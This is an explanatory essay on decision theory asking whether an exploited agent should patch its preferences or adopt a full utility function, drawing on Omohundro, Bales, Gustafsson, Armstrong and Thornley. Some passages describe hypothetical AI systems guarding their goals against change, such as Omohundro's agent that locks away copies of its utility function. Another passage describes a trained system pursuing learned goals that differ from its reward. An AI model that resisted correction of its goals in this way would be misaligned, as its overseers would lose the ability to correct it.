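# After an exploit, is it cheaper for an agent to patch its preferences or to adopt a utility function?

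## What does it mean to exploit an agent's preferences, and what are the two repairs?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it wants and believes. It is mostly concerned with whether the agent's preferences are consistent, rather than what they are. One old way to show that they are inconsistent is to describe a series of trades that the agent would accept one at a time but that would leave it poorer with nothing in return. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump, or an exploit.

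An agent that notices it is losing money this way has a reason to change something, but it is less clear how much it should change. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome. His critics think a much smaller change would stop the losses. Comparing the two repairs requires knowing where the losses come from.

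### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists define strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps using a single relation, liking X at least as much as Y. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but does not like Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other. If it likes neither at least as much as the other, it has a preferential gap, which means it neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as equal.

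Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. A small bonus can distinguish them. For example, a woman who owns a painting might have no preference between keeping it and swapping it for a bundle of her grandfather's letters. If she is indifferent, as she would be between two ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to the painting will make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a gap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats this insensitivity to small gains and losses as the mark of a gap. He needs some such mark because, he notes, an agent that had gaps wherever it would otherwise be indifferent, with nothing else about it changed, would be no easier to exploit than before.

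Some economists would deny that gaps exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* explains that if a preference is just a disposition to choose, then an agent that must choose something either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Gaps make sense if preferences are attitudes, such as judgments about which option is better. The woman can then pick the letters without having judged them better than the painting or just as good.

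### Two exploits

Suppose an agent holds C and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a cent. A trader offers it B in return for C and one cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers A for B and another cent, and finally C for A and a third cent. The agent accepts both offers, so it holds C again but has three cents less. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle as often as he likes, and a thousand cycles would cost the agent thirty dollars.

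People can have cyclic preferences without being foolish. Gustafsson traces one example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which a candidate considers three academic posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the salaries are close and the higher rank has more prestige, but prefers assistant to full because it pays $1,000 more. In Gustafsson's telling, a dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has the original offer and $60 less.

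An agent can incur these losses without a trader. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro imagines preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so driving in circles until he runs out of time and fuel. For him, the problem is that a system loses resources without gaining anything it values in return.

An exploit here is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than if it had not traded. This excludes much of what people ordinarily call exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that fraudsters rely on false information and exploitative employers on economic power. An agent with perfectly orderly preferences is still vulnerable to both.

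A gap makes a different exploit possible. Let A be the painting, A-minus the painting with a dollar less in the owner's pocket, and B the letters. The owner prefers A to A-minus, but she has a gap between B and each of them. A trader offers her the letters for the painting. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. He then offers the painting back for the letters and a dollar, and again she may accept. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

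If the cyclic agent judges each offer in isolation, it strictly prefers every trade and could refuse one only by acting against that preference, so the exploit is forcing. The owner of the painting could keep it at the start, or keep the letters once she had them, without going against any of her preferences. Her preferences permit the losing steps but don't require them, so the exploit is non-forcing. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference, she keeps the painting half the time, ends with the letters a quarter of the time and loses the dollar in the remaining quarter.

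Gustafsson thinks non-forcing exploits are a bad deal for the exploiter, who may end up only trading the letters for the painting. He still considers them a problem for the agent, because an agent that takes both trades has paid for something it could have had for free. He also describes a longer series of offers that he thinks is forcing even against an agent with gaps. This relies on further premises, including that options the agent has already passed up should not affect what it chooses now.

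An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid losing three cents if it knows the whole list of offers in advance and reasons backwards. At the third offer it would pay to move from A to C, so swapping B for A at the second offer would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it stops at B. It has then paid one cent for something it prefers to what it had, which is an ordinary purchase.

The trader can get around this by changing the order of the offers. He first asks for one cent to go away and leave the agent with C. If the agent refuses, he will offer A for C, and if it refuses that, B for C. The agent again reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take B over C. At the middle offer it would choose between A now and B later, and it would take A. The first offer is then a choice between C less a cent and A. Since the agent prefers C to A by more than a cent, it pays to keep what it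 already owned, this time with full knowledge of the scheme. Gustafsson, who designed his arguments to work against agents with foresight, blames the cycle in the preferences, because each choice is reasonable given those preferences.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function assigns one number to each outcome. To evaluate an option with an uncertain outcome, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. In Bales's example, a bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Expected utility works the same way, but uses a measure of how much the agent wants each outcome instead of pounds.

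In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such numbers to exist. The conditions apply to preferences over lotteries, which are options with various possible outcomes of known probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

- Completeness: between any two lotteries the agent has a strict preference or is indifferent, so it has no gaps.
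- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y in its eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third thing in both cases.

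Their theorem runs in both directions. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X and the sums run over all outcomes. If the preferences break any of the axioms, no such function exists. Preferences that have one are coherent.

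No utility function fits either of the two agents above. The cyclic agent's preferences are not transitive. To match them, u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. The painting owner's preferences are incomplete. She doesn't prefer the painting to the letters, or the letters to the painting less a dollar, but any value of u(B) would give her one of those preferences. If u(B) is lower than u(A), she prefers the painting to the letters. If it is equal or higher, it is also higher than u(A-minus), so she prefers the letters to the painting less a dollar.

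The theorem does not involve exploits. To conclude that an agent that can avoid exploits has a utility function, someone has to show that violating any one of the axioms exposes the agent to loss. Gustafsson claims to show this for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Completeness is the axiom people doubt most readily, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes it as perhaps the most questionable.

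An agent can also satisfy the axioms without doing any of the arithmetic. Bales separates two claims about an agent that maximizes expected utility. The stronger claim is that it has explicit probabilities and utilities, calculates with them and picks the option with the highest total. The weaker claim is that it chooses as if it did, whatever goes on inside. An agent that acted purely from habit would satisfy the weaker claim if its habits happened to be consistent with one another. Bales needs only the weaker claim because he wants to predict behaviour, and the inner workings make no difference to that, though they do matter to an agent that has to spend time and computation on them.

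### The two repairs and what they cost

A patch is a change that blocks one exploit, or one class of exploits, and leaves the agent's other preferences unchanged. The cyclic agent could drop its preference for C over A and keep the other two. The owner of the painting could keep all her preferences and adopt a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse to buy the painting back at a loss after giving it up.

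In wholesale adoption, the agent replaces its preferences with a single utility function and then chooses by expected utility. This also determines preferences that played no part in the exploit. Suppose the cyclic agent assigns utilities of 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. This removes the cycle, but it also makes the agent indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, a gamble it may never have considered, because both have an expected utility of 2. An agent could also become coherent through patches alone, if they happened to remove every violation of the axioms.

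We can compare the two repairs by the resources each takes to install, the resources each takes to run, the losses the agent suffers before it finds an exploit, and the preferences it gives up.

To patch its preferences, an agent must diagnose one exploit and find a change that stops it. Adopting a utility function requires a number for every outcome the agent might face, and the numbers must reflect how strongly it wants each outcome as well as how it ranks them, or it will misjudge gambles. The agent can use a general method instead of listing every outcome. Gustafsson compares complete preferences to a pocket calculator, which works out each sum as needed instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers. But the agent must still find a method that yields rankings it can accept. Bales adds that the agent could spend this effort on other things. It can also lose money to people who understand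 the stock market better than it does, and it might gain more by studying finance than by revising its preferences.

At each decision, a patched agent may have to remember which options it has turned down, and an agent with a utility function may have to calculate expected utilities. Bales reports that this calculation becomes intractable once the agent describes the possible states of the world finely enough. Some researchers argue that it is no easier for the agent merely to act as if it maximized expected utility, because an agent that always chose correctly would in some way have solved the intractable problem. Bales does not think this settles the matter, since the agent can use an approximation or a coarser description of the world, though a coarser description leaves out things that may matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that an agent with limited resources might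 manage to obey the axioms only by giving up even approximate success at what it originally wanted.

Losses suffered before an exploit is discovered matter most for an agent that patches its preferences, because it may have to be exploited first. These losses can be large. If the cyclic agent's preferences survive small changes in its wealth, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the agent rationally pays more than $1,000,000 at the first step for something it already had. But an agent loses nothing to an exploit that nobody carries out, and Bales observes that a would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. The odds of meeting such a person don't affect Gustafsson's arguments, because he is asking whether the preferences are rational and does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.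 His arguments can therefore succeed completely without settling whether immunity to exploitation is worth acquiring.

To become transitive, a cyclic agent must also give up at least one of its three strict preferences. Bales considers an AI system that prefers C to A and trains a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which makes things worse by the first system's preferences. A patch that removes the cycle by reversing that preference has the same drawback.

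A utility function would remove the gap in the painting owner's preferences. She might assign 10 to the painting, 9.5 to the letters and 9 to the painting less a dollar. She would keep her one strict preference and gain two new ones, for the painting over the letters and for the letters over the painting less a dollar. Whether that counts as a loss depends on why she had the gap. If she had never thought about how the letters compared, she would be completing her preferences, but if she had thought about it and found no answer, she would be committing to a ranking she does not believe.

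## Why would an exploited agent adopt a whole utility function, and what would it pay?

An agent that has lost three cents to a trader has a reason to guard against that trader, but it is less obvious why it should adopt a utility function, which puts a number on every outcome, including those no trader has offered it. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems converge on having a utility function, whatever design they start from. He explained the reasoning in a talk the same year (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007) and returned to it in his 2008 paper and talk on AI drives.

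### From one loss to every possible loss

Anything an agent wants to do takes some space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and with more of these it can get more of nearly anything else. Omohundro calls a weakness in an agent's preferences a vulnerability if it makes the agent waste these resources.

Economists had argued differently. Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms and asked readers to agree that a rational agent obeys them. Omohundro thought this a poor basis for prediction, because an AI system produced by some complicated process has no particular reason to obey anyone's axioms. But if the system loses something by breaking an axiom, it has a reason to change whether or not it accepts the axioms.

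Some of the pressure comes from other agents. Someone who notices a cycle in an agent's preferences can take money from it, and a species that discovers a weakness in another species' behaviour can live off it. But this pressure only removes weaknesses that the environment has exposed. Omohundro gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have outbred males like this one, but it hadn't, so natural selection hadn't removed the weakness.

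Competitors and natural selection thus act only on weaknesses that cause losses in situations that arise. An agent that can inspect and rewrite itself can also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said such an agent would consider all possible vulnerabilities and have an incentive to eliminate every one, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He took the expected utility theorem to show that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximized expected utility. On this account, an agent that keeps removing its weaknesses ends up with a utility function even if it never set out to get one.

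An agent might prefer to adopt a whole utility function at once because repairing cycles one by one requires finding each of them first. If it compares a thousand outcomes two at a time, it has 499,500 comparisons to keep consistent and 166,167,000 groups of three in which a cycle could occur. Giving each outcome a number takes only a thousand numbers and rules out cycles, because no number is greater than itself. The same numbers also rank every gamble over those outcomes.

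Omohundro also had reasons for wanting a utility function that are unrelated to traders, and one is the division of resources. In his 2007 talk he considers how to divide the space in a body between the heart and the lungs. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should shift space to the heart until a little more would do equal good in either place. This requires a common measure of good. A program that plays both chess and checkers has the same problem dividing its time, and it could use a utility function to work out how much a game of each is worth.

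Another reason is that an agent that rewrites itself must pass its goals on to its later versions. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but, after a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist, acquires the goal of burning them. He expects agents to guard against this by stating their goals explicitly. That seems sensible, but it is a stronger reason for explicit goals than for utility functions. The owner of the painting could write down that she prefers having the painting to having the painting and a dollar less, and that she has no view about the letters. A later version of her could read that as easily as a utility function.

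### The condition about expense

In the 2007 talk, the agent's decision to remove its vulnerabilities doesn't depend on the resources required. The argument gained that condition in 2008, so it now predicts a full utility function only if removing even the least important vulnerability is worth the resources. The talk doesn't estimate how much this would take.

Omohundro's own rule for dividing resources suggests that many agents would stop before fixing every weakness. Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses that will lose it $5 each and a thousand that will lose it one cent each, and each costs $1 to fix. Fixing the ten costs $10 and saves $50, a net gain of $40. Fixing the other thousand would cost $1,000 and save only $10, so the agent should leave them alone. Adopting a utility function would remove all the weaknesses and save $60, so it beats the ten repairs only if it costs less than $20.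 The agent therefore needs to know what a utility function would cost before it can tell whether Omohundro's argument applies to it.

Omohundro also considers the storage a utility function requires. An agent that already has a utility function will normally protect it, because a changed function would lead it to pursue something else. But he allows that if the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts it doesn't expect to use, though he thinks this is unlikely to matter. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an agent that hasn't yet assigned utilities, since working out one it will never use wastes effort as well as storage. An agent that followed this reasoning would evaluate only the outcomes it expected to meet.

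In his summary of the 2008 paper, Omohundro predicts only that systems will try to "approximate" rational economic behaviour. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that an AI system could become a utility maximizer in the way he describes, because each step would help it achieve its goal, but they doubt that his argument shows this to be very likely. An agent that can only approximate the ideal gets only part of the benefit.

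They also point out that an expected-utility maximizer would find a small avoidable loss intolerable, but an agent that is not yet one has no reason to share this attitude. It has to judge the repair by its existing preferences. It might also belong to a group whose members have all agreed not to become individually rational, to hold the group together. It could then lose more by leaving than it would ever lose to traders.

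### Does an agent without exploits have a utility function?

Even if the repair were free, Omohundro would still need to get from having no vulnerabilities to having a utility function. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known defence of this last step in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins by asking why expected utility should be the best way to make decisions, when all we have heard in its favour is that academics like it. His answer, like Omohundro's, is that the alternatives are wasteful. Someone who pays a penny to go round a circle of preferences has followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

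Yudkowsky draws on a wider range of results than Omohundro does. Mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind about preferences, degrees of belief and rules for acting on observations. Yudkowsky thinks they all point to the same structure, in which an agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and picks the option with the largest total. He also thinks no rival theory has comparable support.

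These results are good evidence that expected utility is a natural way to organize choices, but weaker evidence that every other way loses money, because they rest on different assumptions. The complete class theorem, for example, shows that a rule for acting on observations avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent can already rank all the outcomes.

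Omohundro's derivation has a similar problem. In the 2007 talk, he divides vulnerabilities into circular preferences, bad bets at known odds (as in roulette) and bad bets at odds people have to judge for themselves (as at a horse race). Suppose a man thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60 per cent chance of winning. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. He has then spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whichever horse wins. To prevent this, he must correct his probabilities, which he can do without changing which outcomes he prefers.

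The owner of the painting has none of these weaknesses. Her one preference, for the painting over the painting less a dollar, is not circular, and her probabilities may be sound. She still has no utility function, because her preferences have a gap. Omohundro's derivation omits completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps, and assumes that an agent without circular preferences has ranked everything.

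She can still lose a dollar to the trader, but that exploit is non-forcing, and a rule about which offers to accept could block it. According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploit can establish completeness when the question is what AI systems will do. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his own purpose of modeling how such systems behave, but he doesn't try to show it.

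Defenders of Omohundro's conclusion can reply that every theorem assumes something, and that once we assume completeness there is a perfectly good theorem about exploits. Suppose that for any two situations X and Y, an agent has a definite amount P(X, Y) that it would pay to move from X to Y. The amount is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose also that no trader can lead it round a circuit and come out ahead. Then

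if P(X, Y) > 0 and P(Y, Z) > 0, it follows that P(Z, X) < 0.

If P(Z, X) were zero or more, the three amounts would add up to more than zero, and a trader could collect that total each time he led the agent from X to Y to Z and back to X. So an unexploitable agent that would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z must demand payment to move from Z back to X.

The theorem assumes completeness by assuming that the agent has a definite price for every move. The painting's owner has no such price for the letters. The theorem is sound, but it applies only to agents without gaps in their preferences, so it can't give her a reason to fill hers. The reply successfully defends the claim that cycles are costly, but anyone who wants her to rank the letters needs another reason.

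Simplicity might be one reason to adopt a whole utility function. Given a capable agent with gaps in its preferences, it is usually easy to describe another agent that fills each gap somehow and is otherwise the same. The new agent chooses only things the old one could have chosen without going against its preferences, and it needs no special rule to keep it from trading in circles. For instance, if the painting's owner ranks the letters below the painting, she keeps the painting. On this view, the agent with gaps is equally capable but more complicated.

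This argument is good for a designer starting from nothing who does not care how the gaps get filled. It is weaker for an agent that already exists, which must fill the gaps itself and live with the result. A designer may also have left a gap on purpose, for example so that a system would have no preference about whether its operators shut it down. The simpler agent, with that gap filled, would lack the feature the designer wanted.

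Omohundro's three kinds of vulnerability also leave out continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales shows that this agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether the risk is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The agent gets the safety it pays for, so nobody has made it lose something for nothing, even though the payment looks extravagant.

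Bales imagines an AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100. The system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether spending the £100 another way offered a better chance of the same benefit, so it may not be easy to swindle. If it adopted an ordinary utility function, it would have to put a finite value on preventing that suffering, which it had refused to trade away. Bales notes that mathematicians have modelled agents without continuity since the 1950s, so the system could put its other preferences in order and keep this one.

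### Reversing preferences to break a cycle

The agent with cyclic preferences does have something to gain from a utility function, but no utility function can preserve all three preferences. The differences in utility between A and B, B and C, and C and A always add up to zero. If one is positive, another must be negative, so the agent has to reverse a preference. Otherwise all three are zero, and the agent no longer cares which of A, B and C it has.

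Suppose the original system in Bales's example would have paid five cents to have C instead of A. When its successor pays a cent to swap C for A, it is paying for an outcome that is five cents worse by the original's standards. The successor takes this loss only once, because it then keeps A, while the original could have gone round the cycle indefinitely. Bales also notes that his example assumes the original cares about the outcomes themselves, whoever brings them about. If it cared only about its own trades, it would not mind what its successor bought.

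An agent with three options can look at each preference and decide which it would miss least, but with more options, cycles can overlap. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, B to D, D to A and C to D. It has one cycle through A, B and C and another through A, B and D. If it deals with them separately, it might reverse its preference for C over A and then the one for D over A. It could have removed both cycles by reversing only its preference for A over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, D, A. This favours adopting a whole utility function, since an agent that considers all its preferences together may keep more of them.

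But finding the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences is hard in general. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem, because they draw each preference as an arrow, or arc, and look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the number of options rises. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but their work still grows explosively in the hardest cases. The problem is no easier if the agent wants to protect its strongest preferences instead of the largest number.

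An agent can settle for an ordering of its options that isn't the best one. For any ordering, either it or its reverse will agree with at least half of the agent's strict preferences, and simple adjustments will usually do much better. If the agent has only a few small cycles, it can easily find the best ordering. Finding it is a bigger problem for an agent whose many preferences form overlapping cycles, and Bales gives a reason to think that capable agents will have such preferences. An agent that notices more detail in the world can form preferences about more of it, so it has more chances to be inconsistent and more trouble noticing when it is.

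### Choosing numbers to fill a gap

The painting's owner can adopt a utility function without reversing any of her preferences, but too many utility functions fit them. If the painting is worth 10 to her and the painting less a dollar is worth 9, any value for the letters is consistent with her one strict preference. The value she picks determines which trades she would make. Suppose every further dollar is also worth one unit. If the letters are worth 9.5, she would trade them for the painting and pay up to fifty cents to do so. If they are worth 0, she would pay up to ten dollars to make the same trade. If they are worth 30, she would instead give up the painting and up to twenty dollars to get the letters.

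All of these functions protect her from the trader who sold her own painting back to her, so losing the dollar doesn't help her choose between them. If she has preference gaps between every pair of ten options, she could rank them without ties in 3,628,800 ways. Whichever ranking she chose, she would still have to decide how far apart the options are in utility before she could evaluate a gamble.

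She could pick a function at random, which takes almost no effort. But she would then pay money to act on it, as she would if she picked 30 and a stranger offered her the letters. Or she could think harder about what the letters mean to her, which takes time and may not produce an answer. Which is worse depends on how often she will face the choice. If nobody will offer her the letters again, neither a random number nor having no number will do any harm.

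A random choice is more dangerous for the kind of agent Omohundro has in mind. He expects an agent to defend its utility function once it has one, and in the 2007 talk he describes the agent making copies and locking them in safe places. It would protect an arbitrary number as carefully as a deeply held value. While the owner has a gap, she can still change her mind about the letters without giving up anything she now prefers. Once she has adopted 9.5, she has a reason to resist becoming someone who would pay more.

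She could try to avoid this by giving the letters whatever value she would reach after more thought. That keeps the question open, but to choose in the meantime she needs probabilities for the conclusions she might reach and a way to compare how strong her preferences would be under each. These are hard to find for the same reason the original number was.

### Calculating expected utility

To use its numbers, the agent must weigh every possible state of the world, and the count of states grows very quickly with the detail of the description. If the agent describes the world by answering ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 states. Twenty questions give more than a million, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

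Planning ahead makes this worse. If the agent has ten possible actions at each step and can observe any of ten results, ten steps allow 10²⁰ different histories. A computer evaluating a billion histories per second would need more than 3,000 years. Merely acting as if one maximized expected utility may be no easier. Bales takes this argument from 2018 work by van Rooij and colleagues and by Bossaerts and colleagues.

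Any agent that thinks ahead has to do some of this work. To be sure of avoiding a loss, the painting's owner has to predict what she will be offered later, whether or not she has a utility function. Exact maximization also requires her to weigh all the possibilities, including those that would make no difference to a simpler rule.

An agent can quickly reduce the number of states it has to consider by describing the world more coarsely, since each yes-or-no question it drops halves that number. But if its description of a painting leaves out the frame, a trader may be able to take the frame for nothing. Bales thinks expected utility would still be a good, though imperfect, model of an agent that approximates.

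Bales also suggests that an agent could reduce the burden by maximizing expected utility only in some situations, such as those it meets most often or those where someone is most likely to exploit it. An AI system that deals mainly with people, for example, might guard against the tricks that people can play. According to Bales, this would bring many of the benefits of general immunity with less of the burden. It would also make the two repairs harder to distinguish, since an agent that uses a utility function with traders and its old preferences for everything else has made something closer to a large patch than to a wholesale change.

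### Trusting the new function

An agent would face all of these drawbacks even if it could write down what it wants correctly. It might get this wrong, and a utility maximizer tends to sacrifice anything its function leaves out. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore call such agents "totalitarian". If an agent forgot to include something it valued, its later self would trade it away for the smallest gain in anything the function did include, and would not want to correct the mistake. They think an agent could reasonably conclude that adopting a utility function was too dangerous, especially if it did not understand itself well.

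Omohundro sees the same danger and says that an agent will deliberate carefully before modifying itself, because a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He concludes that it will study itself and make its goals explicit, whereas Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that it might leave its goals as they are. Who is right about a particular agent depends largely on how well it can find out what it values.

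It may be difficult for an AI system that learned its goals in training to adopt a utility function that matches them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a system to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for the chests it opened. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless. It had come to pursue keys as well as chests. If such a system took its official reward as its utility function, that function would not match the goals it acted on.

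Salib, a law professor, describes an obstacle for AI systems that try to make themselves more capable. He does not discuss adopting a utility function, but the same obstacle applies. A programmer can read the reward that a system received in training, but the goals the system learned from it are spread over billions of internal parameters, and Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to read them. An agent that cannot read its own goals cannot check whether a utility function matches them. Salib expects AI systems to recognize the danger of changing themselves before they learn how to do it safely, and to hold off until then.

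The comparison is inexact because a system may need new training to become more capable, and that training can change its goals in ways it did not choose. An agent adopting a utility function could first write one, compare its rankings with the agent's existing preferences, and keep those preferences until it was satisfied with the function. This would catch errors in the cases it tested, but would be less useful for choices it had never considered. The utility function was supposed to let the agent make those choices without examining each one.

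## What does a patch look like, and what does it cost?

An agent that patches its preferences avoids most of the work of writing a utility function and most of the risk of writing the wrong one. But it has to follow a new rule whenever it trades. The rule may be as narrow as a ban on one swap or as general as a method for comparing plans. More general rules prevent more losses, but the agent needs more foresight and a longer memory to follow them.

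### Banning trades

The cyclic agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can stop losing three cents a round by never swapping A for C. It keeps all three preferences but no longer acts on its preference for C over A. This rule takes almost no effort to add or follow.

The ban works only if the trader repeats himself. He can instead charge the agent a cent to go away and leave it with C, as in the scheme that works on agents with foresight. That scheme never involves swapping A for C, so the ban doesn't stop it.

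The ban also blocks good trades. Suppose the agent would pay up to five cents to have C instead of A. A friend gives it A, and a stranger then offers C in return for A and one cent. Accepting would be worth four cents to the agent, more than it loses in one trip round the cycle, but the ban makes it refuse. If the agent limited the ban to cases where it had earlier paid to give up C, it could accept the stranger's offer, but it would have to remember what it used to own.

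The painting's owner might try a broader ban and refuse every swap unless she strictly prefers what she would receive. She would turn down the letters, so the trader could never sell her own painting back to her. But he might have been planning to offer her the painting and a dollar for the letters, and by refusing the first swap she would miss the chance to gain that dollar.

One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that many real systems avoid money pumps but far fewer take every certain gain. The other thinks a system built to get results has an obvious reason to do both. The owner's ban makes the agent avoid money pumps but doesn't ensure that it takes every certain gain.

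### Settling preferences when a loss threatens

Stuart Armstrong, who with Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned Omohundro's prediction, has proposed a more flexible patch. He imagines an "unlosing" agent that starts with whatever preferences it has, including gaps and cycles, and adds an instruction not to lose anything pointlessly. The agent keeps track of its past choices and settles a preference only when leaving it unsettled would cause a loss.

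Armstrong's earlier post *Money pumping* argued that people are vulnerable to such schemes only to the extent that they depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and concluded that following other decision theories loses money. That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if only agents that break an axiom can lose money this way, an agent might break one and still avoid the loss by watching for it, as the unlosing agent does.

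The cost of a patch depends on how early the agent starts watching for cycles. Suppose the cyclic agent starts with C, buys B and then A, and only then notices that buying C would complete a cycle. If it stops there, it has paid two cents to exchange C for A, although it prefers C to A. Armstrong notes that it would do better to spot the cycle at the start and keep C.

A reader of his proposal gave a harder case. Suppose the agent receives A, B or C at random, and then has two chances to pay a dollar to trade for something it prefers. If it gets A, it trades for C and then for B. If it gets B, it trades for A and then for C, and if it gets C, it trades for B and then for A. It never returns to its starting point, so a rule against going in circles never applies. But it has spent two dollars and still has an equal chance of ending with A, B or C, as it would if it had refused to trade.

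Armstrong answered that the agent would not make this mistake if offered a direct choice between the random draw and the same draw minus two dollars, because it would prefer to keep the money however it broke the cycle. He took the example as a good argument for breaking cycles early. That weakens the case for waiting, because an agent has to look for a cycle to break it early. But it only has to look among the options it expects to face, and there may be few of these.

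According to Armstrong, an agent that writes a utility function does the work at the beginning, while an unlosing agent, which patches its preferences instead, spreads the work over its life. He thinks patching looks better the more complicated the ideal utility function would be.

An unlosing agent's final preferences depend on accidents, such as which option it started with. Armstrong replies that adopting a utility function is no less arbitrary for an agent with a cycle. The agent's preferences can't determine which of them it should reverse, so the choice has to depend on something else.

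Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, made a more serious objection in a comment on *Model of unlosing agents*, Armstrong's sketch of how such an agent could work. He thinks rationality is about winning, not about avoiding the appearance of losing. An agent can look consistent by sticking to its past choices, but to win it has to find the right utility function. Suppose the cyclic agent settles on keeping A to save a cent, and later realizes that having C would be worth five dollars to it. Staying consistent would then cost it far more than the trader could have taken. Armstrong partly allows for this by suggesting that an agent with limited abilities might accept a few pointless losses in return for flexibility.

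### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

Thornley, the philosopher whose doubts about completeness Bales reports, has proposed a rule that works without filling any gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down an option X, it will not choose anything it likes strictly less than X.

The rule lets the painting's owner accept the letters, but doing so means turning down the painting, so the rule then forbids her to buy it back for a dollar. She can obey without acting against a preference, because she has no preference between the letters and the painting less a dollar. If she tosses a coin to decide on the first offer, she ends up with the painting or the letters, each half the time, and never loses the dollar.

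Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices (backward induction). Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it strictly preferred X to both, it would foresee this and take X. So if it goes on, either it doesn't strictly prefer X to Y or it doesn't strictly prefer X to Z.

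Suppose the rule forced the agent to act against a preference at the next choice. The rule would have to forbid Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leave only Z, even though the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent would also prefer X to Z. But we have just seen that if the agent preferred X to both options, it would have taken X.

The same reasoning works for longer lists of options. If the rule allows an option, it also allows everything the agent strictly prefers to that option. The rule can therefore remove the worst options from a list without removing any that the agent strictly prefers to one that remains.

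Without transitivity, the proof fails. Suppose the cyclic agent gives up A for C, and someone then offers it B. It prefers B to C, but it also prefers A, which it turned down, to B, so under the rule it keeps C. This prevents the second of the two bad purchases in the random draw, but only by overriding the agent's strict preference for B over C.

The assumption about foresight is harder to meet in practice. Suppose a man turns down a job at $50,000 to work abroad, because he has a preferential gap between the two jobs. The foreign firm unexpectedly closes, and the first firm now offers him the same job at $49,000. He prefers the job he turned down to both the new offer and unemployment, so the rule forbids both, but he has to choose one. Thornley would blame the loss on the man's ignorance rather than his preferences. That is fair, but the man still needs an exception to the rule for surprises.

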